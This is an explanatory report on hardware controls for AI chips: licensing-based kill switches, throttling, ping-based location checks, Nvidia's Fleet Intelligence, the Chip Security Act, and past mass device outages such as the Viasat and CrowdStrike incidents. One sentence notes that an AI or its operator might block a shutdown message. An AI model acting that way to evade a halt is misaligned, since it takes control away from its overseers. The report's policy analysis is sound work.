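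The design depends on features that are fairly common in modern chips. It needs the usual signature check on firmware, and rollback protection, which stops an owner from reinstalling an older signed version that lacks the license check. It also needs memory that keeps its contents without power and is hard to alter, to record which licenses the chip has used. Nvidia's documentation for the H100 describes the signature check and rollback protection, and Petrie infers that the H100 also has such memory because rollback protection needs it.

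Petrie couldn't tell how much of that memory is free. If the chip recorded each license by burning an electronic fuse and had 100 spare fuses, each license would have to last about 18 days to cover five years, which would make an emergency halt slower still. His alternative is for the chip to send the regulator a request containing random data at each start-up, much as the blocks do in his later design.

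Petrie estimated that a firmware proof of concept would take three months, a sturdier version six, and deployment perhaps a year. A more secure version in new hardware would take two to four years. He thought the firmware change would probably be simpler than the cap Nvidia put on cryptocurrency mining in 2021, because it wouldn't have to tell one kind of work from another. But within weeks of launching the first capped graphics card, Nvidia mistakenly released a test driver that removed the limit.

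The firmware version is weaker because each chip has only one check, which relies on hardware that wasn't built to resist tampering by its owner. Someone with physical access might alter the meter or disable the halt. If a signed release had a bug, people could keep using any chip that hadn't yet been updated to the corrected version. Anyone with the manufacturer's signing key could produce firmware that ignores licenses. Al Ramiah and colleagues rate firmware licensing as easy to introduce but low in tamper resistance. Petrie acknowledges the weakness but argues that attacks needing expensive equipment would be hard to repeat reliably across thousands of chips.

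Getting the firmware onto chips already sold is also difficult. Petrie proposes a legal requirement or, failing that, making favorable treatment on future purchases, and perhaps the warranty, depend on installing the update. These incentives work on companies that want to stay on good terms with the manufacturer and the US government. A smuggler who already has H100s has no reason to install an update that would disable them. The switch would therefore first reach new chips and those in law-abiding data centers, and these are the chips at risk if the licensing system fails.

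### What exists and what is only on paper

No one appears to have publicly demonstrated a data-center accelerator that stops when an outside authority withholds its license. The closest public demonstration used an ordinary processor. In November 2023, researchers at the Future of Life Institute and the start-up Mithril Security showed how the security module of an Intel processor could restrict unauthorized use of an AI model (Fist, 2024), but the demonstration did not control the chip itself.

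The embedded design has not been built. Engineers have published its individual parts, including compact signature circuits and random-number generators of about 70 transistors, but combining thousands of them with a working accelerator is a separate engineering problem. Petrie concedes that the blocks could complicate the chip's physical layout and that leading chip designers would have to do much of the work. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Samar Ansari places the design among metering mechanisms that still need research and development, a category for plausible ideas without working prototypes. He considers its redundancy a strength but notes that the blocks are exposed across the chip, with no single tamper-proof boundary around them.

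Ansari also considers adapting the performance counters already in the H100, which track arithmetic operations, memory use and power. This would be the cheapest option, but he thinks it would be the weakest against a determined opponent, because firmware can access the counters, which were made for debugging.

In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026), the Princeton engineers Ma and Forzani, with two coauthors, used a detailed software simulation of Nvidia's A100 to test restricting parts of the chip's memory system, a gentler intervention than halting the chip. Cutting one shared cache to an eighth of its size slowed the phase in which a language model processes the prompt by about 80%, but barely affected the phase in which it produces its answer. Increasing the cache's delay eightfold slowed the answer phase instead and barely affected the prompt phase.

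Ma and Forzani object that a complete shutdown would also disrupt harmless work and create a single point of failure. A throttled chip would still function, so a mistaken order would do less damage. But their system must be triggered by either a detector on the chip, which would require advances in interpreting AI systems, or a signed message from outside. They acknowledge that an AI or its operator might block the message, the problem that led Petrie to use expiring permission.

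The timetable is a problem for the emergency argument. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop adequate hardware security, and Ansari, citing the same report, adds another 4 years for enough chips to have it, for a total of 5.5 to 8 years. But Al Ramiah and colleagues cite a forecast that AI labs could cross critical danger thresholds as early as 2027 or 2028. If that forecast is right, only the firmware version could be ready in time.

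Growth in chip sales would make the older chips matter less. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every 10 months. If that growth continued for four years after all new chips began to include the blocks, chips without them would provide about 4% of that computing power. Other makers' chips would need the blocks as well.

### Keeping the switch from stopping legitimate work

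Petrie writes that his embedded design must prevent evasion and also stop anyone from exploiting the blocks to prevent legitimate use, leak data or alter computations. He recommends auditing the finished design and taking apart a sample of manufactured chips to look for unauthorized changes. He also recommends licenses that last for days and backup copies of the keys in several places, to guard against a lost connection or lost keys.

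He gives less attention to who might want to cause a shutdown. The two adversaries he describes, a secret billion-dollar project and a government that already holds some of the hardware, both want to unlock chips. A hostile intelligence service might instead try to shut down someone else's data center, and it would look for different weaknesses.

In the firmware design, a chip accepts any validly signed license whose number is higher than the last one it used, and the rules Petrie lists don't limit how far the number can jump. Someone with the signing key could issue a license with the largest possible number. A chip that used it would reject every genuine license afterward and halt when its allowance ran out. The attacker would still have to get the false license into the owner's systems, and limiting the size of the jump would fix this weakness. The main embedded design avoids the problem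 by using random numbers, chosen by the blocks, instead of license numbers.

Faulty blocks could also stop legitimate work. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of failing in the locked position, about 1% of chips with 10,000 blocks would have at least one locked by mistake. Data centers already replace failed accelerators, and scattered faults like these would add to that work without bringing down a site. A design error common to all the blocks could disable a whole generation of chips, and a software update might not be able to fix it because the blocks are circuits. Petrie says manufacturers can reduce the risk with the methods they use for the other ready-made circuits in a chip.

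Each block needs a license for its own random number. For a million chips with 10,000 blocks each, renewing twice a day, the authority would need to produce 20 billion signatures a day, or more than 230,000 a second. Unless one signature could cover many blocks, the authority would have to keep its signing key on machines that run continuously and take requests from data centers around the world, instead of locking it away for occasional use.

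## The case for checking chips without being able to stop them

Licensing would make every chip depend on an authority that must keep answering its requests. Some supporters of chip controls would do without that authority. In a verification-only design, a chip proves its identity, state or location to an outside party, but neither a message nor a missing reply can halt it. Inspectors, prosecutors and the chip's maker then act on what the checks find.

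This approach makes sense if governments mainly lack information about smuggling, and they probably do. They can already punish the smugglers they catch. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) reports that US authorities arrested a man on October 1, accusing him of sending more than $300 million worth of GPU servers to China with papers for Malaysia and Singapore. But they catch few smugglers. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, while indictments and journalists have exposed a little over ten schemes. A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale is a chance to divert it.

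Refusing to sell is also a penalty, because AI companies need new chips every few years. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Nvidia put Megaspeed, the Singapore company accused of helping to supply China, on a no-sale list after some inspections of its shipments were blocked. By then Megaspeed had reportedly bought billions of dollars' worth of processors. Regular checks might have given an earlier warning.

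Mistakes also do much less damage. If a database error marked 10,000 properly held chips as diverted, a license authority that refuses renewals automatically would stop them all. Under a system that only checks chips, someone would call the owner and perhaps send an inspector while the chips kept working. An error that affected every chip would give investigators far too many false alarms to handle, but it wouldn't take any data center offline.

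The drawback of checking chips without being able to stop them is that a chip in an uncooperative country keeps running after the checks have exposed it, and nobody can use the system for an emergency halt.

### Measuring distance with a ping

A ping-based location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server in a known place. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 km per millisecond. If the answer arrives 1 millisecond after the message left, the signal covered at most 200 km there and back, so the chip is within 100 km of the server. In general, a round trip of $t$ milliseconds means the chip is at most $100t$ km away.

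The true distance is usually much shorter, because cables don't run straight and network equipment adds delay. An owner can slow the answer down but can't make it arrive before light could carry it, so routing traffic through another country can't make the chip look closer than it is. Rerouting does fool the simpler method of looking up where an internet address is registered. The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026) reports that the security firm Lava found 32 restricted Nvidia chips at addresses that appeared to be in China. Lava cautioned that a proxy could have made hardware elsewhere appear to be there.

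Suppose an exporter sells servers to a data center in Singapore, and the checks require each chip to answer a Singapore server within 5 milliseconds. A chip connected by fiber can pass only if it is within about 500 km. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, so an answer from there would take at least 26 milliseconds through fiber. Even a radio link, which carries signals at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum, would take about 17 milliseconds. Servers smuggled to Shenzhen would therefore fail the check however good their connection.

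The method is weaker near a border. If a chip in northern Vietnam takes 4 milliseconds to answer a server in Hanoi, that delay alone does not rule out the Chinese city of Nanning, about 330 km from Hanoi. More servers narrow the area, because the chip must be within range of all of them. An answer within 2 milliseconds to a server 150 km south of Hanoi would rule out Nanning, which is more than 400 km from that server.

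The chip must also prove that it sent the answer itself. The server includes a random number in each message, and the chip signs it with a private key designed never to leave the hardware. If a smuggler moved the chip to Shenzhen and left an ordinary computer in Singapore to answer, that computer would have to fetch each signature from Shenzhen, and the server would detect the delay. But a smuggler who extracted the key could store it on the Singapore computer and run the chip anywhere.

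Signing also takes time. If a chip needs 5 milliseconds to sign, the area where it could be extends another 500 km in every direction. The server can subtract the signing time, but only if nobody can make the chip sign faster than expected.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, concludes that such timing checks are much less precise than GPS but harder to falsify, and are precise enough for export enforcement. It also finds that a software-only version looks feasible and fairly cheap.

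### What an answer proves

Attestation establishes a chip's identity and what software it is running. In Nvidia's version, the GPU takes short fingerprints of its firmware and settings, called measurements, and signs them with a key whose certificate traces back to Nvidia. Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service compares the measurements with reference values that the company generates with each firmware build, and returns a pass or a fail.

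A pass shows that the chip is genuine and runs known firmware, but not where it is, so a location check also needs the ping. Even together, they don't show who is using the chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that could be running an American company's regional cloud services or be part of a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China.

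A missing answer proves less, because the chip may be in a smuggler's warehouse but may also be broken, switched off or in a data center with no outside connection. Suppose 500 chips out of 100,000 have been diverted and none of them answers. If 2% of the legitimate chips also fail to answer, that adds 1,990 chips, and only about one in five of the chips that don't answer has been diverted. If nine in ten of those legitimate chips answer again within a month, 199 are still missing, and the diverted share rises to about 72%. Inspectors then have a short list of chips worth visiting. An automatic shutdown at the first missed answer would have stopped about four legitimate chips for every diverted one.

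A smuggler could report the missing chips as scrapped. Nvidia could counter this by asking customers to return dead parts, and a customer who reported scrapping unusually many chips would stand out anyway.

### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already runs a service that does some of this, called Fleet Intelligence, which data centers can choose to use to monitor their GPUs. Nvidia introduced it in 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026. The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server's host processor. The agent collects readings such as power use, temperature, errors and the health of the links between GPUs, and sends them to Nvidia's cloud service. The agent can also request attestations, which the service runs daily or on demand.

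In its 2025 announcement, Nvidia said the agent "cannot modify GPU configurations or underlying operations". Outsiders can check this claim because Nvidia has published the agent's source code, and operators can save a sample of the output locally to see what the agent collects. But the agent builds partly on DCGM, Nvidia's toolkit for managing data-center GPUs, which can also change settings such as a GPU's power limit. The agent is therefore read-only because its programmers wrote it that way, and a different version could change settings. Checking the published code also helps only if it matches the program an operator installs.

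The service was not designed mainly to catch smugglers, and its checks on chips' location and identity are limited. Nvidia's technical post of May 2026 explains how the service groups servers that an operator has enrolled at the same site, but describes no independent way to locate them. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the system uses communication delays to assess location. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) says Nvidia hasn't specified how it will verify locations during audits. Attestation, which provides cryptographic proof that chips are what the server reports, works only on the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The service monitors the older Hopper chips, including the H100 and H200, without that proof.

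On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out GPU capacity) outside the United States to use the tool. According to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*, the press release describes Fleet Intelligence as a way for customers to "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. Nvidia also said it would keep checking customers' sites after delivery.

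Nvidia said Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. That is less than a quarter of the 450,000 chips that smugglers may have taken into China in two years, and customers who volunteer for monitoring are unlikely to be the worst offenders. The new rule should bring in some companies that wouldn't have volunteered. Nvidia gave no start date, and TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* notes that the company disclosed no penalties for customers who refuse.

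Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified before the Senate Banking Committee three days later. He conceded that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China. He blamed a supply chain too complicated to track and said the diversion happened somewhere among "our customers' customers' customer". He presented Fleet Intelligence in his prepared testimony as a way to detect and prevent diversion, according to Tom's Guide's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling*. Remote disabling doesn't appear to have been a major topic. The Korea Times and Tom's Guide did not include it in the main points they reported. The chairman, Tim Scott, discussed smuggling and Chinese developers' remote use of chips abroad in his opening statement, according to the transcript that Hendrix (2026) published.

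### What the Chip Security Act would require

The latest published text of the Chip Security Act appears to be the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provision, which would give the Commerce Secretary a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered chip that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable verification, "to the maximum extent practicable", of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern, using techniques feasible when the bill becomes law.

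The bill's definition of a mechanism includes software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, so both periodic audits at the buyer's site and ping-based checks would count. Commerce would choose which mechanism to use. Rehman, who stresses that she has no legal background, objects that periodic inspections need not be unannounced, so an owner could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, the bill would also require manufacturers to share credible information about diversion and Commerce to study further safeguards against misuse and theft.

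The main provision covers chips abroad, so most American data centers would fall outside it. That limits how many chips would share the same software because of the law, although a maker might find it simpler to install it on all its chips.

The bill's supporters may have overstated its protection against kill switches. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the bill explicitly forbids them, but the clause it cites only bars reading the bill as requiring one. The clause treats geofencing, which would make a chip stop or slow down outside a permitted area, the same way. Under that wording, the bill would neither require nor prohibit either. Commerce already has broad authority over chip exports and might be able to demand a switch under other laws. The Fund wrote before the committee passed its version of the bill, and it is unclear whether the clause survived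 unchanged.

The Chip Security Act has not become law. Several lawmakers want to attach it to the annual defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, according to a Reuters report in The Standard on December 2. The House passed its defense bill in July by 219 votes to 206, but a Senate vote to begin debate failed that month, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Rehman expected the final text in December. As of December 4, no published final text appears to include the Chip Security Act.

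### Industry's objections and CSET's assessment

Technology and chip trade associations have argued that location checks are untested and need years of review, that many data centers have no outside connection, and that tracking would put buyers off. The Action Fund replies that air-gapped sites could use audits or certification instead. It also says that prototypes already run on H100 chips, and it quotes Nvidia as saying that such software is "technically feasible to develop". In November 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that Nvidia had privately told Representative Bill Foster much the same, according to a summary by Newsroom America. Nvidia's decision to use Fleet Intelligence for location audits makes it harder to argue that the checks are infeasible, but it doesn't show that they work against smugglers who try to defeat them.

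Nvidia also played down the problem, saying in October that the diversion found in recent court cases came to less than half of one percent. Court cases include only detected diversion, so the figure can't show how much there is. The objection about buyers remains a matter of judgment. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Richard Rudometkin, an executive at a reseller with a hub in Malaysia, worried about another layer of compliance but would gladly adopt the tool if it helped his customers get chips. Nobody is likely to be as willing to adopt a remote switch.

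The most detailed independent assessment is *Tracking AI Chips*, a report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It compared physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software and geolocation on whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria, and that every other method fell short on security.

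The CSET researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs. Physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks. The result depends on the range of costs and smuggling rates the researchers chose, but it deserves some weight because it held across so many combinations. They still say that ping-based checks have serious limitations and want inspections as a supplement. On deterrence, Feldgoise says the checks would raise smugglers' costs, but that it's impossible to know exactly how much.

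CSET would let companies use any method that passes its four tests. Based on Nvidia's technical post, Fleet Intelligence is closer to the inventory software that CSET found insecure than to a ping-based check. Adding timed, signed answers would fix much of this security problem, at least for chips that support attestation.

### Whether checking removes the risk of failing together

Verification-only designs remove the most direct danger, because an attacker who broke into the verification service could not order any chip to stop. The attacker could still make smuggled chips look legitimate, or legitimate ones look smuggled. Thousands of data centers could also come to share the same agent, attestation service and database, and a problem in any of these could spread among them.

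The agent is harmless only as long as nobody replaces it. Operators install it on Linux servers with package managers, which normally run with administrator rights. If an attacker slipped malicious code into an official release, it could crash or erase the servers of every operator who installed it, without damaging the GPUs. Lava found a less serious flaw in DCGM Exporter, a related Nvidia monitoring tool, that let outsiders crash the monitoring without a password. Nvidia fixed it, and the GPUs could presumably have kept computing without the monitor.

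Data centers already accept similar risks from drivers and management controllers, so the agent adds to a risk they already take. Its makers can keep the increase small, because a location check only has to pass a random number to the chip and return the signed answer. That takes a much simpler program than monitoring the whole server does. The program could run without administrator rights, and each operator could decide when to update it.

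Even if a chip has no way to stop itself, operators can have the software that assigns work leave it idle when it fails attestation. Some cloud customers already want this, because attestation lets them withhold confidential data from a GPU that can't prove its state. If operators applied the same rule to all work, an outage at the attestation service could idle healthy chips in many data centers. With daily checks spread evenly and results that expire after 24 hours, a quarter of the chips would lose their valid result within six hours of an outage, and all of them within a day. If results lasted a week, no chip would lose its result for six days. The effect resembles license expiry, except that operators choose the rule and can turn it off.

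A longer validity period doesn't help if the service is running but returns wrong results. If Nvidia published faulty reference values for one firmware version, every chip running that version would fail its next check. The remedy is to investigate the failures while still assigning ordinary work to the chips. Operators can do this today, but they might not if a future rule penalized them for using unverified chips.

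Whoever runs the checks would hold a list of where the chips are. Fleet Intelligence also collects their configuration and how busy they are. A thief couldn't stop any chips with this information alone, but could use it to pick sites to bomb or sabotage, or to find every server that runs firmware with a known flaw. Some of this information is already public. Lava found more than 12,000 GPUs belonging to nearly 300 organizations through monitoring pages that operators had left open to the internet, and could see the exact model of many of them.

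A narrower system would limit the loss. It could record that a chip is in an approved country without storing the address, and each maker could keep its own records, as the Action Fund expects under the bill. No design can remove this risk completely, because the checks work only if someone knows which chips should be where.

A verification system could later become a licensing system because it already has many of the same parts, including a register of chips, a secure identity for each one and a service that they regularly contact. A firmware update could add the rule that a chip halts if it doesn't get an approval. Critics can point out that Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence as optional and within two years required it for some customers. The Commerce study of further safeguards could lead in the same direction.

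But the chip maker can change firmware with or without location checks, and Petrie's firmware design would turn that ability into an off-switch without them. Location checks make adding an off-switch cheaper and easier to imagine, though it is the signing key that makes it possible. Engineers can't stop a future Congress from requiring an off-switch, but they can make the change visible by publishing the software and letting independent experts inspect the firmware. Operators who control their own updates could then refuse the change or at least delay it.

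Some of this is easy to test. Nvidia could switch off attestation for a week at data centers that volunteer and count the jobs that stop. Independent engineers could examine what rights the agent has on a server and who can publish a new version. If no jobs stopped and the agent could not alter the server, the checks would add little risk of a shared shutdown beyond what data centers already accept from their other software. Congress could also turn the clause about kill switches into a prohibition, so that a later Congress that wanted them would at least have to repeal it openly.

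## What past mass shutdowns of devices show

Nobody appears to have disabled AI accelerators across many data centers at once, on purpose or by accident. Other devices have failed together because of something sent to them remotely, and investigators have published detailed accounts of several cases. These accounts help answer two questions the chip proposals leave open: whether one remote path can disable a fleet, and how long the fleet would stay down.

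### The attack on Viasat's modems

On February 24, 2022, as Russian troops invaded Ukraine, attackers disabled tens of thousands of modems that connected to the KA-SAT satellite, which provides broadband to homes and businesses across Europe. The American company Viasat had completed its purchase of the satellite in April 2021, and Skylogic, a subsidiary of the satellite operator Eutelsat, kept running the ground network during the handover.

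Viasat, in its *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), traced the intrusion to a misconfigured VPN appliance, a device that lets people connect to a private network from outside. Through it, the attackers entered the trusted network from which Skylogic managed the service. They then reached the section that controls the modems and sent commands to a large number of them at once. The commands overwrote data in the modems' flash memory, which keeps its contents without power, so the modems could no longer connect.

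At about 03:02 UTC, several modems in Ukraine started sending heavy malicious traffic that made it hard for others to stay online. Staff forced those modems off the network, but others took their place. Around the same time, the number of connected modems began to fall slowly. Then, from about 04:15, large numbers of modems across much of Europe dropped off over roughly 45 minutes and did not try to reconnect. The episode lasted about two hours. Engineers were already working on the network when the largest wave of modems went down, but they couldn't stop it.

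Viasat counted several thousand affected customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. Most of the active modems in Ukraine went offline. The damage was limited to the part of the network that Skylogic ran. Government customers and those on the mobility service, which Viasat managed directly, were unaffected even though they used the same satellite.

Viasat described the destructive commands as legitimate management commands, so it was unclear how they had done so much damage. Guerrero-Saade and van Amerongen, of the security company SentinelOne, proposed an explanation in *AcidRain*. They had found a program that someone in Italy uploaded to a malware-sharing site on March 15. The program, which they named AcidRain, overwrote a device's files and storage and then restarted it. They suggested that the attackers had used the management system to send it to the modems. Viasat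 then told journalists that their analysis was consistent with its own findings, and that the attackers had run the program using a legitimate management command.

The security blog Reversemode (2022) examined the modem's software and found a function that let the management server install and run any program without a signature check. That matches Viasat's description. Once the attackers controlled the server, they could therefore run their own programs on the modems without stealing a signing key.

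AcidRain wiped the storage that holds the modem's software, but Viasat found no damage to the electronics and no sign that the attackers had tampered with the firmware files it distributes. Viasat said that a factory reset could fully restore the modems. But a wiped modem couldn't connect to receive a repair, so someone had to deal with it on site.

Mark Colaluca, Viasat's chief information security officer, and an official from the US National Security Agency gave more details at the Black Hat security conference in August 2023. The Record summarized their account in the headline *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents*. CyberScoop reported that Colaluca thought the attack was broader than people had first understood and that the attackers knew the system in detail. But AcidRain was crude, trying one possible storage location after another. Perhaps the attackers understood the network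 better than the modems, or wanted a tool they could use again elsewhere.

Viasat's claim that modems sent malicious traffic remains in dispute. Gregory Falco, who co-wrote a paper at Johns Hopkins University on the attack, told Aerospace America there was "absolutely no empirical evidence" for this traffic, because a wiped modem cannot send anything. But modems that the attackers had not yet wiped could have sent it, and Viasat at first attributed the traffic to only a few modems. The later account of two incidents also supports Viasat's claim. The dispute matters little for the risk to data centers, since everyone agrees that the wiping program disabled the modems.

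### Two hours to disable, eight weeks to reconnect

Viasat largely stabilized the network within hours, but restoring the wiped modems took much longer. Some customers received a fix over the air. For others, Viasat decided that sending a new modem was quicker, even though a factory reset could have repaired the old one. Viasat sold the service through distributors and usually had no direct contact with users, so the distributors had to find the affected customers. By March 30, nearly five weeks after the attack, Viasat had shipped almost 30,000 replacements.

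The best record of the recovery comes from the German wind-turbine maker Enercon. The attack cut off remote monitoring and control of 5,800 of its turbines in central Europe, with a combined capacity of more than 10 gigawatts. The turbines kept running. Enercon said in its first statement, carried by Evwind, that they would operate in automatic mode and could regulate themselves.

The attack lasted about two hours. By March 22, 26 days later, Enercon's crews had reconnected just over half of the turbines, at 677 wind farms, according to the company statement in Windfair's *ENERCON regains control of more than 50% of captured turbines*. By April 19, 54 days after the attack, more than 95% of the turbines were reconnected, at 1,217 farms, according to Evwind's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online*.

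The crews, working around the clock, averaged 26 farms a day up to March 22 and 19 a day after that. Enercon had secured many modems early on, according to Modern Power Systems, so travel and labor probably slowed the work more than a shortage of parts did. Enercon reconnected some farms through mobile networks instead. Many farms had no backup link, and Enercon began preparing one to install afterward.

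### Routers at one American provider

Between October 25 and 27, 2023, customers of one American internet provider found that their routers had stopped working and showed a steady red light. Support staff told them they would need a new unit. Black Lotus Labs, the threat research team at the telecommunications company Lumen, investigated and found that 49% of the modems visible on the provider's network had disappeared from public scans over that time (Lumen, 2024).

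The number of routers destroyed is less certain than early coverage suggested. The Hacker News (2024) reported Lumen's original estimate of more than 600,000 routers across three models. In June, after hearing from a vendor or partner, Lumen said the attack had mainly hit ActionTec routers, and that the others may have disappeared from its scans because the provider took steps to limit the damage. Lumen's count of internet addresses showing an ActionTec router fell by about 179,000. That is probably a better estimate of how many routers the attack destroyed, although addresses don't correspond exactly to routers.

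Lumen identified Chalubo, common malware that gives an attacker remote control of a device, as the main program involved. Lumen could not tell how the attackers got in. It found no published flaw for the two ActionTec models and suspected weak passwords or an administration page exposed to the internet.

The firmware was probably corrupted, but Lumen never recovered the program that did the damage. It inferred corruption because a factory reset fixes most other router faults, and here the provider had to replace the hardware. Lumen was highly confident that someone had caused the outage on purpose, because a maker's faulty update would normally affect the same device model at other providers too, and this damage stayed within one provider.

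The attackers could have gone further, at least in principle. In one month, Lumen saw more than 330,000 internet addresses worldwide that it considered infected with Chalubo, controlled from 75 servers. Only one control panel took part in the destruction. Many operators may have been running the same malware for different purposes, so no single one may have been able to destroy all of those devices. But the episode weakens the idea that an attacker must be a government at war, because Lumen found no overlap with any state-backed group it tracked.

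### Poland's wind farms and heating plants

On December 29, 2025, during snowstorms and cold weather, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a manufacturer, and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, attributed all the attacks to one group in its *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026). The farms kept producing electricity, but local grid operators lost contact with them.

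At each farm, the attackers entered through a device that combined a firewall with a VPN. Its login page was open to the internet and asked for only a password. Operators in this industry often use the same passwords at several sites, so one stolen password may have given the attackers access to many of those sites. From the firewall device, they reached the substation equipment that connects the farm to the grid.

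In this case, the attackers did damage firmware. Most of the farms used Hitachi controllers that still had their default login details, which the attackers used to load corrupted firmware that left the controllers stuck in a restart loop. Newer firmware versions could have checked the file's digital signature, but the feature was off by default and nobody had turned it on. The check also had a flaw that Hitachi fixed only in a later release, so turning it on would not have been a complete defense.

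The attackers also deleted every file on controllers from the Polish maker Mikronika and, at two sites, removed files that protective relays needed to start. They reset small networking devices, changed their passwords and gave them unreachable addresses, which made the devices harder to recover. At the large heating plant, security software on the computers detected and blocked the wiping program.

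Several details suggest limits on how far one attacker can go. The attackers automated some of the work, damaging devices in order of network address, but each kind of equipment needed its own method. Where the operator's control-room computer had a password other than the default, they tried to guess it, failed, and left the machine alone. CERT Polska also calculated that the Polish grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 farms had stopped generating.

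A smaller heating plant, which serves about 50,000 people, fared worse. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, describes how the attackers reached it from one of the wind farms. The farm's mobile router had a SIM card for a private network that the local grid operator used to connect its equipment without the public internet. A misconfiguration let any device on this network contact any other. The attackers began scanning the network on December 18, found a controller at the heating plant that still had its default password, and used that controller to get into the plant's systems.

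On the morning of December 29, the attackers put several industrial controllers into stop mode and locked them with a password. A steam turbine and part of the water-treatment system shut down. Plant staff reset the controllers to factory settings and reloaded their programs from backups. The outage was short, and no customer lost heat or power. The attackers stayed in the network for nearly three hours after repairs began. They also ruined the storage of the controller they had used to get in. A factory reset did not fix that controller, and laboratory specialists could not recover its data.

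The plant was undergoing maintenance that day, so managers at first blamed a contractor. CERT Polska suspected an attack only because it knew about the other attacks. An operator who can't tell an attack from an accident may restart equipment before removing the cause.

### CrowdStrike's faulty update

The largest case on record had no attacker. CrowdStrike, an American security company, sells a program called a sensor that watches for intruders on its customers' computers. At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, it sent the Windows version of the sensor a small file of new patterns to look for. Computers that received the file crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes after sending it, according to the company's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024).

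Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the file had affected 8.5 million Windows devices. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included many that airlines, hospitals and other essential services relied on. Computers that were switched off or disconnected for those 78 minutes were not affected, nor were Mac and Linux machines.

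The crash happened because the sensor's software supplied 20 pieces of information for a certain kind of check, while the file that defined the check allowed for 21. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), nobody had noticed because in testing, and in the first releases that used the check, the 21st position held a wildcard, an entry that matches anything, so the sensor never had to look at the missing value. One of the patterns in the July 19 release contained a specific entry there instead. The sensor tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of the list into memory it shouldn't have accessed, and crashed Windows.

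Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error like this stops the whole computer, whereas a fault in an ordinary program usually closes only that program. This part also loads early in startup to catch malware that starts early, so on many machines Windows crashed again at each restart, before the sensor could download the corrected file.

CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty update in little over an hour, but its customers had to remove it from their own machines. According to GeekWire, the fix was to start each computer in safe mode, which runs Windows without most added software, and delete the faulty file. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* reported that staff had to do this machine by machine unless they could automate it. Computers with encrypted disks usually also needed a long recovery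 key. Cloud companies could repair some of their virtual servers more easily, because they could fix a server's disk from another machine.

Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, said the airline had to reset 40,000 servers by hand after the CrowdStrike outage and lost $500 million over five days (OPB, *Delta’s CEO says the CrowdStrike outage cost the airline $500 million*, 2024). Across all customers, CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reported that more than 97% of Windows sensors were back online by July 24 and about 99% by July 29. The number of sensors online normally varies by around 1% from week to week, so the recovery was more or less complete by July 29.

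CrowdStrike tested new versions of its sensor on its own computers, then released them to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The pattern files bypassed these safeguards, so an airline that kept its servers on an older version of the sensor could still have received the bad file within the hour. The equivalent for accelerators would be a license or configuration message that reaches every chip at once, while firmware goes through weeks of testing.

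### Locks that a remote fix could not reach

A faulty firmware update can also stop a device from receiving the fix. In August 2017 LockState, an American company that sold internet-connected door locks, sent one model an update meant for another. Around 500 locks, many of them on homes rented out through Airbnb, stopped accepting keypad codes, though physical keys still worked. The update also broke the locks' connection to LockState's servers, so the company couldn't send a correction. Owners had to mail part of the lock back for repair or wait for a replacement, which took about one to three weeks.

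LockState's update disabled a tiny number of locks, and nobody had attacked the company, but no technician could have fixed the locks on the spot with a standard tool. They stayed unusable until new or repaired parts arrived.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Trigger | Devices affected | Time to spread | Repair | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LockState locks, August 2017 | Firmware for a different model | About 500 locks | Unclear | Part mailed back, or replaced | About 1 to 3 weeks |
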